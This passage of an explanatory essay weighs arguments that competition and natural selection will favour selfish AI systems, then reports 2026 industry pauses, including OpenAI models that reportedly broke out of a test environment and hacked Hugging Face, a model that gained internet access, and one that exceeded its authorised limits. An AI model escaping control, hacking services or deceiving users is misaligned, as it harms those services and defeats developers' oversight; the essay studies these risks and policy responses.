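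Even so, a machine supplied essential parts of a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. That is superhuman performance in at least one part of one field, but superintelligence requires it in almost every field. Mathematics may also suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check every step. Still, people who think machines cannot surpass humans now need to name the abilities in which machines will fall short and explain why progress in those abilities will stop.

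### Natural selection among AI systems

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would take over from humans. Boudry and Friederich point out that many such predictions relied on an outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards perfection, which made machines look like the obvious next stage.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, avoids that mistake. He starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which mentions genes, and argues that AI systems will meet them all:

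1. **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. Companies, armies and private users will want different AI systems for different purposes.
2. **Retention.** New versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, reuse their training data and imitate their rivals.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Customers abandon worse products and competitors copy better ones.

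Web browsers already change in this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built a replacement on Chrome's underlying technology. Hendrycks expects AI systems to change much faster, because a new generation might take minutes instead of decades.

His main fear is that competition will favour selfish systems, by which he means ones whose behaviour helps them spread, often at the expense of others. An AI system instructed to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it may earn its owner more money. If such reckless systems start as 1 per cent of the total and produce 10 per cent more copies per generation than careful ones, they will be the majority after 49 generations, even if nobody wanted this.

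The same reasoning predicts rising intelligence only if more intelligent systems spread faster. They often will, since customers pay for systems that can do more. But a small, cheap model may be good enough for most jobs, just as natural selection stops enlarging brains once the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The most intelligent machines could still become more intelligent even if most machines did not.

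Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too loose to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many gentle, obedient animals because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. They can also foresee some effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, none of which happens in ordinary natural selection.

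This can reverse the toy example's result. If testers find and withdraw one in ten reckless systems each generation, the 10 per cent advantage becomes a slight disadvantage (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and reckless systems gradually become rarer. Both cases satisfy the three conditions, so the conditions can't show which case is more realistic.

Market competition need not make products more dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich note that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed, thanks to regulation, legal liability and, in aviation, customers who cared about safety. They recognise that AI has a far wider range of uses and that its developers do not fully understand it. But breeders selected for the traits they wanted without understanding genetics, with occasional accidents such as poisonous potatoes.

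The comparison with aviation is weaker when the fault is deception. Everyone learns about a plane crash, but an AI system that misleads its users may keep selling because they do not notice. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from testers, so deception cannot explain how selfishness first evolved. This is a fair reply to an argument from natural selection, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because selfishness might arise during training in some other way, which they do not discuss.

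They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources. OpenAI's models temporarily escaped the company's control in July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune does not describe the models copying themselves, so they were not yet a feral population, but the incident suggests that developers' control is less secure than a breeder's.

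Selection by developers can also increase intelligence, and so far it has, because they have selected for more capable systems. Breeders have sometimes done the reverse. Domestic pigs and sheep, for example, have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives. If developers are like breeders, machine intelligence will keep rising only while they want it to or cannot stop.

### The pauses of 2026

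Sutton's forecast of succession assumes that humanity has no unified view that could prevent it. Hendrycks is more cautious and says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent both competition and natural selection. Events in 2026 partly tested whether developers can hold back.

| When | What the company did | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for some work and longer for the largest planned runs; smaller-scale training continued |
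| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | One model |
| November | Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks; smaller-scale research continued |

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the shelved model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. The claim that competition prevents any company from stopping, even briefly, is therefore false.

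Anthropic's delay is the best evidence of restraint, because no emergency prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its goals match what people intend) and to protect it from theft. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. The company also joined a major stock index that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

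All these pauses were short or partial and were meant to make further progress safer. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Pausing to repair its security does not show that OpenAI would give up superintelligence, let alone that its rivals would.

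### From separate pauses to a common limit

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for developers to control the pace of progress. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours. Agreeing in principle that everyone should slow down is easier than being the first to do it, and it is harder still to keep going slowly after another company has stopped doing so.

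The US government did little to slow AI development. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord had no legal force, did not require any company to slow down, and did not bind developers in other countries. The Associated Press reported that Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

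On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he called for laws because he thought voluntary steps would not be enough. He proposed that regulators set capability thresholds and that companies not train or release models beyond them without suitable safeguards. He also wanted a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before companies could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

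Such a wait would have little effect while each new model takes many months to build, but it could become important if machines took over the work. Suppose the first successor takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, any number of successors could arrive within 360 days. A 14-day wait after each would limit them to about 26 a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The rule would slow the rise in machine intelligence but would not limit how high it could go.

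OpenAI proposed an actual limit on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but it still considers building smarter AI imperative and is not proposing a permanent halt.

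A ceiling also requires a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity is also hard to use for a limit set relative to people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting text, so a model can have a superhuman score without being more intelligent than a person in other ways.

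OpenAI's proposal does not specify what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement between rivals to slow down might also count as an illegal cartel under competition law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and his company makes its money selling the chips that AI developers use. But the politics could change. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

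A lasting halt would have to include every developer capable of building superintelligence, which makes it much harder to achieve than a pause at one company. If ten such developers each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement in any given year, the chance that all of them kept to it for ten years would be about 0.6 per cent. If inspections and penalties raised the yearly chance to 99.9 per cent, the ten-year chance would be about 90 per cent. This calculation assumes the developers' decisions are independent, but one company's cheating could tempt the rest, and a strong law could restrain them all.

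Countries have sometimes given up a useful technology together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but industry had substitutes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. A ban on superintelligence would probably be more like the biological weapons ban, since a less capable machine is a poor substitute for a more capable one. However, the enormous data centres that developers now use for training are harder to hide than a laboratory.
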